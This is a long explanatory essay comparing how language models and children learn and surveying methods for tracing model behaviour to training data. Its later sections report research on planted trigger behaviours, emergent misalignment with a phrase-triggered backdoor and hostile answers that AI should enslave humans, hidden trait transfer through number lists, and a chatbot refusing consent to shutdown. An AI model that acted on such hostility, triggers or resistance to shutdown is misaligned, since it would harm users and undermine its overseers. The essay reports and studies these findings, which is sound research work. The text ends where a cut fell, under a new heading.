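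Children process grammar much as adults do by about age five, when they have heard roughly 50 million words, according to studies cited by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that 100 million words are more than enough for a child, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text. A child who hears about 10 million words a year would take 100,000 years to hear a trillion words, the top of that range.

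The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests what a model can learn from an amount of language closer to what a child encounters. In its main tracks, models train on up to 10 million or 100 million words. A standard test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

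The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed was GPT-BERT, the winner of the second edition. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score around 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%. The models did much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists consider most revealing. On one test of these, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65% and was barely better than chance at forming questions. Training on 50 million words did not help with the questions.

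The comparison is rough. Most of the models went through their text between three and ten times, which gives them an advantage over a child, who hears each sentence once. But the test may miss some of what a model has learned, because the probability of a sentence depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the organisers of the third edition capped the words a model could read in the larger track at a billion, including repeats. Many entrants tried presenting easy text before hard text, but new designs and training objectives worked better. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) adds a multilingual track for the fourth edition.

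The kind of text a model is trained on seems to matter little. Models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, and Bazin and colleagues found no consistent advantage for speech across the studies. They take this as a sign that children and models learn differently. The result also suggests that training a model on language more like what children hear will not, by itself, make its mistakes more childlike or its learning easier to trace.

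The amount of training text affects how easily a model's learning can be traced. Someone reading 250 words a minute could get through 10 million words in about 670 hours. A trillion words would take more than 7,000 years, so nobody could read all of a large model's training text to check what it contained. Small models also need little enough computing that researchers can retrain them with some of the text left out. Entrants in the third BabyLM had to submit copies of their models from many points in training, at first after every million words, so that researchers could compare the models' progress with children's.

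Nobody has such a record for a child, but a few families have produced a small part of one. Three children wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of one boy's recordings to train a network that learned to match video frames with what people were saying at the time. When given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

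In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake (2026) extended the work to all three children and some 500 hours of video. The best networks scored 51%, 49% and 43% on new pictures from the same child's life. Training on about 3.5 times as much data from the first boy raised the score on the original test to only 63.2%.

A data set of this size makes it possible to study why one network learned more than another. Vong and Lake counted the moments when the words clearly matched the picture, and they suggest that having more of these moments makes a network more successful. They found 9,320 for the child whose network did best and between 3,200 and 3,600 for each of the other two. The networks rank in the same order by clear matches as by performance, but three children provide only weak evidence, and the second-best network came within two points of the best with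 little more than a third as many clear matches.

These networks show that some word meanings can be learned from a child's-eye view without any special machinery for language, but not that children learn this way. The networks could go through the recordings up to 100 times, and what they learned transferred poorly to photographs of objects on plain white backgrounds. On those, the first boy's networks scored 36 to 37% and the other two children's scored 30% and 28%, barely above chance. A parent whose toddler could find the ball at home but not in a picture book would be surprised. Here a child and a network differ in what counts as a familiar case, which makes the network's errors harder for people to predict.

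### New combinations of familiar parts

Someone who understands "Anna pushes Ben" also understands "Ben pushes Anna". Psychologists use the term "systematic generalisation" for this ability to handle new combinations of known parts. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in the 1980s that artificial neural networks lack it and therefore cannot be good models of the mind.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, answered them with meta-learning, which means training a network on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. They gave the network a constantly changing stream of tasks that all required it to combine parts, and it came to generalise about as systematically as people did.

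*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar result with combinations of colours and animals. After meta-learning, a network did well on pairs that were not in the examples it had been given. Like people on this task, it also did better when examples of the same kind were grouped in blocks than when they were mixed.

These results make it hard to argue that networks are incapable of systematic generalisation. Whether a given network can do it seems to depend on its training. Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders can reply that the networks needed exercises designed to teach this skill, and that the tasks were small and artificial. But people have years of practice at combining words before they enter a laboratory, so it isn't obvious that the networks had an unfair advantage.

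Meta-learning may also explain part of why networks need more data than people. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* attributes deep learning's need for many examples to its weak inductive biases, meaning that a new network has few built-in expectations about what it will find. Practice on many related tasks can supply such expectations, and people already have many of them. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes a test in which people given fewer than ten examples learned new kinds of object faster than the strongest networks tested, though these were convolutional networks, an older design for processing images.

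This matters for predicting errors. An employer who has checked that a new clerk can add up an invoice and convert euros into dollars would reasonably assume that he can add up an invoice in euros and convert the total. With a network, she would have to test the combination too. The difference matters little for traceability, because a correct answer to a new combination does not show how the learner produced it.

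### Forgetting, and learning within a conversation

Training a neural network on a new task alone with backpropagation often destroys much of its ability on the old one, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. By contrast, a French speaker who takes up Spanish may mix up a few words, but she will not lose her French within a week. Song and colleagues trained networks alternately on two sets of pictures of clothing. Networks that used prospective configuration forgot less of the set they were not currently being trained on than networks that used backpropagation. Developers who use ordinary backpropagation usually limit the forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new.

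People tend to keep a skill and forget how they learned it, as the woman kept her French and forgot the lessons. A network may lose the skill while its developer still has all the training data and a saved copy of the earlier weights. This makes the network's learning easier to trace than a person's, but its errors are harder to predict. An update meant to improve one ability can damage another without the developer noticing, so tests run before the update are no longer strong evidence of how the network will perform.

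A language model can also learn without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If a user explains a made-up word and gives two examples, the model can often use the word correctly in its next reply. Everything new is in the activations, so it is lost when the conversation ends unless software saves the text and supplies it again later.

People have no such division. According to *Grand Challenge at the Frontiers of Synaptic Neuroscience*, a brain doesn't have separate modes for storing information and using it, and it keeps working while it learns. Someone who hears the made-up word at breakfast may still know it next year.

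The source of in-context learning is easier to trace than the source of learning in the weights, because it is in the conversation. A user can delete one of the two examples, run the same model again and see whether the reply changes. It is still unclear how training gave the model the ability to learn from a conversation. That ability seems to require a great deal of text. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that BabyLM models have too little data to develop it reliably, and they cite earlier research in which the parts of the network it depends on formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In-context learning can also make errors harder to predict, because a model that passes every test in a fresh conversation may behave differently after fifty pages of someone else's instructions.

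### Learning the wrong cue

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive a military Humvee. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), he would steer for a few minutes while the network learned to link pictures from a camera with his movements, and then let it take over. This worked until the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau grabbed the wheel just in time.

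He could not work out what had gone wrong by inspecting the network, because its knowledge was spread over many connections. He found the cause by testing its responses to many different images. The network had been using the grass beside the road to determine which way the road went, and the bridge had no grass.

A network with two weights shows how this can happen without any fault in the training. Suppose one input measures the bend in the road from the edge of the tarmac and another from the grass. The grass fills more of the picture, so its signal is twice as strong. For a bend of 1, the inputs are 1 and 2, and the correct steering is 1. The output is p × tarmac + q × grass, and both weights start at 0. The gradient for each weight is the error times its input, so q grows twice as fast as p. Learning stops when the output is right, at p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 =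 1.

The network now steers perfectly on every road with grass, and four fifths of its steering comes from the grass. On a bridge the second input is 0, so the network turns only a fifth as far as it should. The weights p = 1 and q = 0 would have worked on both, but they fit the training data no better than the learned weights. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a cue that goes together with the right answer in training but not everywhere else.

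A recent case comes from the small language models in BabyLM. To turn "The dog can swim" into a question, a speaker moves "can" to the front. This example fits both a word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and a grammatical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "The dog that is barking can swim", the word-order rule produces "Is the dog that barking can swim?", and the grammatical rule produces "Can the dog that is barking swim?"

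Children hear few sentences that separate the two rules, yet they reliably learn the grammatical one. Bazin and colleagues report that networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not reliably learn it. Another test, MSGS, checks whether a model favours superficial rules, such as whether "the" comes before "a", or grammatical ones, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Most entries in the first BabyLM challenge favoured the superficial rules, and the winner of the 100-million-word track had only a weak preference for the grammatical ones. Models trained on vastly more text do far better at grammar, so networks can move past the superficial rules, but doing so took far more data than a person encounters.

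People take shortcuts too. The participants who mistook Sebastian Weisdorf for a celebrity used familiarity as a guide to fame. Someone who sorts letter strings by their endings relies on a similar shortcut. *Modelling cognitive flexibility* gives the example of a student who assumes that Spanish words resemble Italian ones. This often helps, but it will lead her to say something like *cane* for a dog, when the Spanish word is *perro*.

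A learner driver might well follow the grass verge without noticing. She would still be unlikely to swerve on a bridge, because she knew what roads were for long before her first lesson, and her instructor could correct her in one sentence. Pomerleau's network had only a few minutes of driving to draw on. Large modern networks have far more, so they differ less from people in this respect than his did in 1991, but their shortcuts may involve cues that no person would think of using. According to Scientific American, a team led by the computer scientist Jeff Clune found in 2014 that image networks would label a pattern of black and yellow stripes as a school bus. Such patterns had the same effect on networks trained on different data, so the mistake was consistent, though few people would have predicted it.

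Shortcuts mainly make errors hard to predict, since a network that relies on one looks competent until the cue disappears. They also make the source of a behaviour harder to find. Pomerleau's network learned to follow the grass a little from every picture of a road with a verge, so removing any one picture would have changed almost nothing.

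## Can a learned behaviour be traced back to the training that produced it?

Dean Pomerleau knew what his network had learned from because he had done the driving himself. The developers of a large language model have not read most of its training text, so when the model does something unexpected, they have to search for the cause.

Developers can start from a behaviour and search for the training examples behind it, or they can save copies of the model during training and use them to see how the ability develops. Both approaches have worked, mostly on small models and on behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained in. But even when developers know exactly which data produced a behaviour, they sometimes could not have predicted it by reading the data.

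### Removing an example on paper

The obvious way to find out what a training example contributed is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs. An influence function instead uses the finished model to estimate what would change if the example were removed. Statisticians have used the idea since the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning.

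Suppose training has found the weights θ that give the lowest average loss over n examples. At that point the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so their pulls on the weights cancel out. Without example z, the remaining gradients add up to minus the gradient of z, or −∇L(z, θ). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so if training then continues, the weights begin to move in the direction of ∇L(z, θ).

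They stop where the slope is zero again. How far away that is depends on how sharply the loss curves. The Hessian, H, is a table of the average curvature for every pair of weights, so the total curvature is n times H. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives

change in θ from removing z ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ).

The Hessian is a table of numbers, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, is the equivalent of dividing by it. To estimate the effect on a particular answer, one multiplies each weight's change by the rate at which the loss on that answer changes with that weight, and adds up the products.

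An ordinary average is enough to check the formula by hand. Let the examples be the numbers 1, 2 and 6, let θ be a single number, and let the loss for each example be ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 3. The gradient for each example is θ − z, which gives 2, 1 and −3, and these sum to zero as they should. Each example's curvature is 1, so H is 1. By the formula, removing the 6 should change θ by (1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1, from 3 to 2, whereas the true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

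The estimate is too small because it divides by the curvature of all three examples, although removing the 6 also removes its share of the curvature. Dividing the pull of 3 by 2 instead of 3 gives the correct change of 1.5. With a million numbers, this error would be negligible for any one of them, but it matters again when a large group is removed at once. In the three-number example, adding the separate estimates for the 2 and the 6 predicts a mean of about 2.33, but the true mean is 1. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a term to the formula to correct this, which made the estimates for groups more accurate in linear models.

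The calculation requires much more computation in a deep network. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, which would take up two million terabytes at two bytes each. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the Hessian by calculating only its effect on the one list of numbers they needed, but even that requires further approximation at the scale of a language model.

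The estimate also becomes less reliable in large networks. The derivation assumed a loss shaped like a single bowl, but large networks usually stop training where the loss is nearly flat in many directions. Dividing by a curvature of 0.001 instead of 0.002 doubles the estimated change, so a small error in the curvature of a flat direction can greatly distort the estimated effect of an example. The formula also ignores the order of training, which affected the result even in the one-weight network.

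The method works well when its assumptions hold. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked a digit that it misread. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that mistake, they retrained the classifier without that image. The predicted changes closely matched the real ones.

### Influence in a language model

Before 2023, influence functions had been applied only to networks with up to 300 million weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to networks with up to 52 billion, using EK-FAC, a compressed approximation of the Hessian. In one example, a chatbot replies that it does not consent to being shut down because it enjoys living and learning. The researchers searched for the training passages that had contributed most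 to this reply.

For a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 passages shared only short strings of words with the reply. One, about Anglican churches in colonial America, contained the word "existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage came from a novel in which a lonely spaceship computer pleads with its crew to stay. The next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. The larger model seemed to have drawn on passages that resembled the reply in theme rather than wording.

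Grosse and colleagues give several reasons for caution about concluding that the chatbot learned its fear of death from science fiction. They could search only a fraction of the training text, and their calculation left out the chatbot's further training. Influence was also spread over many passages, so no handful of them explained a typical reply. Most importantly, influence estimates for neural networks are known to be poor predictors of what happens when a model is retrained without a passage, and nobody retrained this model without the novel. The estimates come closer to describing how a small adjustment would change the finished model, and Grosse and colleagues expected them to miss major reorganisations during training.

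One unexpected finding about how such models generalise was that a passage's estimated influence dropped almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases. A person who reads that Canberra is the capital of Australia can usually name either one when given the other.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether further training had converged. Their third reason is that the formula estimates changes in weights, which do not necessarily correspond to changes in what the model does. This problem is more fundamental because a better approximation would not remove it.

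### Finding the same words

A simpler method is to search the training text for the model's words, without examining the weights. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens for models whose training text is public. It looks for the longest stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the training text, then ranks the documents that contain them.

Such a match proves that the text was in the training data, which may be all that a publisher or an author wants to know, but not that the document caused the reply. Similarly, someone may own an atlas that contains a fact she learned elsewhere. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes data that contributed to a behaviour from sources that merely support what the model wrote.

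The search can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the text into short fragments that occur in many programs, and the true source no longer ranked first. Renaming the variables in a copied program would therefore hide its source from the search without changing what the program does.

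Even a correct match may not cover the part of the reply that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same method on a model's answers to moral questions. Little of the text matched the training data word for word. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's written reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in the decision itself. This kind of search can show where the model's phrases came from, but hardly anything about why it made its decision.

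### Tests with a known answer

Tracing methods are hard to check on a real model because nobody knows which training documents produced a given behaviour. Researchers have therefore begun to teach models things that only a few documents could have taught them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained a four-billion-weight model on invented facts, such as a made-up computer function that always returns the same value. They then asked about each fact in a format the training documents had not used, and checked how many of the right documents each method ranked at the top.

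When each fact appeared in only one training document, a popular tracing method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10%, and another method, EK-FAC, dropped from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. Real training text is full of both repetition and near misses, so TRAK will probably work poorly in practice. A keyword search called BM25, which does not use the model, did well throughout.

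BM25 had an advantage here because each invented function had a unique name. It also finds documents that state a fact, and those may not be the documents that influenced the answer. Matlin and colleagues describe earlier research in which influential documents supported an answer without stating it, for example by making a particular kind of answer more likely.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two fixable causes. First, the usual gradient shrinks as the model becomes sure of a word. If the model gives the right word a probability of 99%, the gradient is only a hundredth as large as it would be with a different measure of loss, the negative log-odds. The few words that carry the fact are often the ones the model has learned best, so they count for little under the usual measure. Second, most methods average over a whole document, so irrelevant words obscure the effect of those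 few.

For one simple method, changing the measure alone raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 35%. Scoring only the ten strongest tokens in each document alone raised it to 30%, and both changes together raised it to 100%. In a separate test on an existing set of facts, the new measure also improved predictions of what happened when the researchers retrained a model without the selected documents. This suggests that at least some of the trouble comes from how researchers have used gradients, and that gradients contain more information about the source than earlier results implied.

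Other tests show that the size of the piece of training data matters. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt to make a small model less toxic by deleting the documents that most influenced its toxic replies. Deleting the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at language. When the researchers instead penalised about 2% of individual tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. The deleted documents had contained a few harmful words among a lot of useful text.

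In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a finished model slightly towards a sentence the model had written, and another copy slightly away from it. They then looked for the training texts on which the two copies differed most. To compare this method with others, they took four sentences in a literary style, removed each method's selected texts in turn, and retrained from scratch. Removing the texts selected by their own method made the sentences less likely than removing those selected by any other method. Retraining is the right kind of test, but this one covered only four sentences from a small model.

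Different methods can also rank the training examples differently for the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately well on the rankings, while methods that used different kinds agreed poorly. These methods may measure different things, as the figures 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12 did in the one-weight network. An auditor who reports "the most influential documents" therefore needs to say what kind of influence she means.

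### A planted behaviour

Chatbots also learn by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, called rollouts. A program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This makes tracing harder because the model produces its own training data, and the data change as it learns.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether gradient methods could find the rollouts responsible for a behaviour. The test system, BehaviorTrace, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to write the meaningless string QZXBT whenever a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". Ten ordinary training examples started the habit, and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning followed. During the first 200 steps, rollouts containing QZXBT could earn a large bonus, but only a random half were eligible. A good tracing method should pick out the rollouts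 that received the bonus.

In an earlier, closely matched experiment, Nautiyal had checked that such rollouts caused the behaviour. Leaving them out and retraining lowered the share of test replies containing QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in runs with three different random seeds. Leaving out the same number of other rollouts had no effect. The bonus was available throughout training in that earlier experiment, so the evidence for the main experiment is slightly indirect.

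The gradient methods compared the gradient of each training step with the gradient for writing QZXBT. About 40% of the rollouts they ranked highest had received the bonus, more than four times the share expected by chance. The methods looked successful at first, but Nautiyal also ranked the steps by gradient size alone, with no information about QZXBT.

| Share of top-ranked rollouts that had received the bonus | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
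|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that looked for QZXBT | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Expected from guessing | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Gradient size did slightly better on two of the three seeds. This happened because the training procedure compares the four answers to each prompt with one another. If all four earn the same reward, the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A bonus for one of them creates a difference, so the steps with bonuses tend to have larger gradients. The methods had mostly detected that the model learned something in those steps, and a bonus for an unrelated behaviour, such as writing "banana", would probably have produced the same pattern. Among the early steps in which the model learned anything, every method was within about three percentage points of guessing.

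Part of that failure was inevitable, because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient. Nautiyal therefore calculated separate gradients for individual answers. But by this stage, between 82% and 93% of the answers contained QZXBT, so an answer without it was unusual for the model. Ranking answers by the probability the model assigned them separated those with QZXBT from those without it at least as well as any gradient method did.

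After a correction for this, the results depended on the seed. Each score is the chance that a method ranks an answer with QZXBT above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The direction of the gradient, which ought to carry the information about QZXBT, scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds. The size of the gradient scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. When Nautiyal generated a new set of answers from the second model, the score for direction dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, so an investigator with only the first set could easily have reported that the method worked.

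For all three seeds, the gradient of the QZXBT tokens themselves pointed in the expected direction, provided that the researcher had built the target from places where the string actually occurred in the model's answers. This fits the finding by Yu and colleagues that the evidence is in a few tokens. The result is only a lead, because the behaviour was a single conspicuous string that a text search would have found without gradients, whereas flattery and dishonesty have no such string.

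The experiment used one small model and one form of reinforcement learning, so other systems may behave differently. Its controls are still a reasonable minimum for any claim to have traced a behaviour to its source. A method that cannot outperform gradient size on several training runs has not yet been shown to trace a specific behaviour.

### Models built to show their sources

Some developers try to design models so that the sources of their output are easier to find. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion weights from the company Guide Labs. It comes with an index of about 11 billion pieces of training text. When the model writes a reply, the system converts each part into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieves the training texts with the most similar lists.

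Searching for the training examples most similar to a given case often turns up useful reading, but Madsen and colleagues state that it does not give a causal account. The most similar example is not always the most influential, even in an average. The mean of 1, 2 and 6 is 3, and the closest example is 2. Removing the 2 moves the mean by only 0.5, while removing the 6, the least similar example, moves it by 1.5.

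PRISM, a family of smaller models partly from the same company, builds the connection to training data more deeply into the model. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave each model thousands of prototypes, stored patterns that training keeps close to the model's representations of real text. For each token, the model selects a few prototypes, sums their contributions, and adds a remainder that they do not cover. A reader can see which prototypes favoured a word, look up the training passages closest to them, and switch one off to see what changes.

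On average, PRISM models scored at most 2.5 percentage points below ordinary models of the same size on standard tests. Because each token uses only a few prototypes, Ley and colleagues could store the information needed for influence estimates in advance, which made the estimates 470 times faster than EK-FAC's in one test. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, but Ley and colleagues do not treat EK-FAC's rankings as correct, so the overlap cannot show that either method has found the cause.

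PRISM makes it much easier to see how a stored pattern contributed to one word, but how the pattern formed is less clear. Gradient descent adjusted the prototypes and the rest of the network together over up to 50 billion tokens, and the passages closest to a prototype today may not be the ones that shaped it.

### Watching an ability form

To find out how an ability developed, researchers can follow a network through its training. The best-known example is a small network that learned to add. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI described networks that memorised their training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly began to get new examples right, which they called grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what was happening in one such network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

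The task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine is two, and on this one 100 + 20 is 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network repeatedly on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got nearly all the training sums right but nearly all the others wrong. After thousands more passes through the training sums, it got those others right too.

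By examining the finished weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by rotation. It represented each number as an angle, using sines and cosines, and combined the two angles with the identities taught in school trigonometry. For each possible answer c, it then computed roughly

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is a frequency that the network had settled on. The expression equals 1, its highest value, when c is the right answer. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, which is almost as good. With k = 52, the same wrong answer scores −0.97. The network added up the scores for five frequencies, and only the right answer scored highly on all of them.

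Because the researchers knew the finished mechanism, they could look for it in earlier copies of the network. Throughout training, they measured how well the rotation method worked by itself by keeping only the part of the network's output that came from the five frequencies. They also removed only that part to measure how much the network still relied on memory.

For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, the rotation method gradually developed, but the network still did badly on new sums because the memorised answers interfered. Between about pass 9,400 and pass 14,000, the memorised answers faded and performance on new sums rose sharply. The training procedure included a steady pressure towards small weights, which favoured rotation because it needs much less weight than thousands of separate answers. The jump in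 performance, which looked like sudden insight, came at the end of a long, gradual process that the usual test scores did not reveal.

This is probably the most complete account anyone has given of how a network acquired an ability. It explains how the ability formed, how the network stores it, and how the network works out a single answer. But tracing the ability to particular training examples would reveal little, because each training sum supports the rotation method in much the same way. The researchers also needed to understand the finished mechanism before they could see it forming, and nobody understands most abilities of a large model that well. Even for this task, Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks with slightly different designs can learn a different procedure that gives the same answers.

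Facts are easier to trace than skills because researchers can invent them. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Hoyeon Chang and colleagues continued training language models with up to seven billion weights on ordinary text, and inserted passages about invented people and events. After each training step, they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct completion of sentences about these people and events.

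Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the passage's facts rose, then declined as it trained on other text. If the passage appeared again before the gain had disappeared, the gains accumulated. Repeating a passage word for word led to faster forgetting than rewording it. Chang and colleagues suggest that models can state little about rare subjects because the gain from one mention disappears before the next. Finding a fact many times in the training text would therefore not prove that the model can state it.

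In *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?* (2025), Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues trained models on invented biographies and found a delay similar to grokking. The models first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces were common, and then stopped improving for a while. During this plateau, the parts of the network that retrieve facts about a particular person were forming. The models learned the individual facts only after that. An early biography may have helped to form these parts of the network without the model retaining anything about the person described.

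Recent research has begun to connect particular training texts with particular parts of a network. An induction head is a small component that continues repeated patterns. If "Sebastian Weisdorf" has appeared earlier in a text and "Sebastian" appears again, the head makes "Weisdorf" more likely. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), Jianhui Chen, Yuzhang Luo and Liangming Pan used influence functions to find training texts that helped such heads to form, including highly repetitive material such as the code used to format documents. Removing or adding a few of these texts changed how the heads developed, while doing the same with random texts did not.

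Grosse and colleagues had expected influence estimates to miss the formation of circuits. This result suggests that the estimates can detect it when researchers apply them to a known component and check the answer by retraining. It also shows that a document's contents can be a misleading guide to what a model learns from it. For example, a page of formatting code may have helped a model learn to continue any repeated pattern, including ones in novels and conversations.

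### When the data do not reveal the lesson

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, philosophy or the treatment of people. The researchers then asked the model general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

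A control experiment showed that training on insecure code was not enough by itself to make the model hostile. When the user in each example explained that the flawed code was for a class on computer security, the model learned to write the same kind of code but did not become hostile. The hostility therefore depended on what the examples implied about whoever wrote the code. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase, and it was also hostile only when the phrase appeared. An ordinary test without the phrase would have missed both behaviours.

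Here the immediate source is certain, because the researchers chose the 6,000 examples and compared models trained with and without them. Even so, experts surveyed before these results came out had not expected them, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025). The same paper reports the effect in much smaller models and with other narrow training material, such as bad medical advice, so it was not peculiar to GPT-4o or to code.

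*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, offers an explanation. A pattern of activations became stronger in the hostile models, and the same pattern was strong when a model read quotations from villains and other immoral characters. Artificially strengthening the pattern made a normal model hostile, and weakening it made a hostile model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also reversed most of the change.

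On this account, the model learned what a villain is like from its original training text, and the insecure code made it more likely to act like one. A search limited to the 6,000 code examples would miss part of the cause, and a search of the original text would find stories that had done no harm before the model was trained on the code. Nautiyal cites a 2026 attempt to identify the documents that activate such patterns, but notes that it established only a correlation. Nautiyal also cites evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify this kind of misalignment even when the rewards look harmless.

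In the second case, a search through the data would find nothing. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They kept only numbers in the right format. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists without giving it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

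Hostility passed from teacher to student in the same way. A teacher trained on insecure code wrote lists of numbers, from which the researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave hostile answers to about 10% of general questions, while students of normal teachers almost never did. Neither the researchers nor other language models could find the trait when they inspected the numbers. The trait usually did not pass between different kinds of model, which suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message that any reader could have learned.

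The tiny network from the bear-and-river example shows how this is possible. Its two outputs now stand for numbers (through weight a) and owls (through weight b), and u, a and b are all back at 1. The teacher takes one training step towards an owl output of 2, at a learning rate of 0.1. This raises u and b to 1.1 and the owl output to 1.21. It also raises the number output to 1.1, because both outputs depend on u.

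The student starts with all its weights at 1 and trains only on the teacher's number output, 1.1. Training raises a and u together until both are about 1.049, because 1.049 × 1.049 is about 1.1. The student's owl output is now also about 1.049, although it was never trained on owls. If a starts at 1.2 instead, the student's number output also starts at 1.2, which is too high, so training lowers u and the owl output falls.

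Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If student and teacher start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small enough step, then training the student on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move it away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. The proof covers one small step, whereas real training takes many, so it helps explain the effect but can't be used to predict how strong it will be.

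In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Simon Schrodi and colleagues looked for the numbers that carried the preference. They found that much of the effect came from rare tokens in the lists, at points where teachers with different favourite animals would have chosen different tokens. When they left these tokens out of training, the preference was mostly not passed on. Rewording the training prompts could also block it. The preference therefore had an identifiable source in the data, but finding it required access to the teachers, because the tokens look like any others.

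Tracing a learned behaviour back to its source can require information that most models' training records would not contain. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million purchased lists of numbers, and the model starts to talk about owls. She could save every list and every training step and still be unable to explain the change. She would also need to know which model wrote the lists and what that model had been instructed to love.

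## What can be read from the parts of a trained network?

A developer who cannot find out why her model favors owls can still examine the finished model, although its numbers are unlabeled. To learn what a part of a network represents, researchers usually start by collecting the inputs that activate it most. They guess what those inputs have in common and use the guess to predict how the part will respond to new ones. Then they alter the part and see whether the network behaves differently.

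### From watching a neuron to altering it

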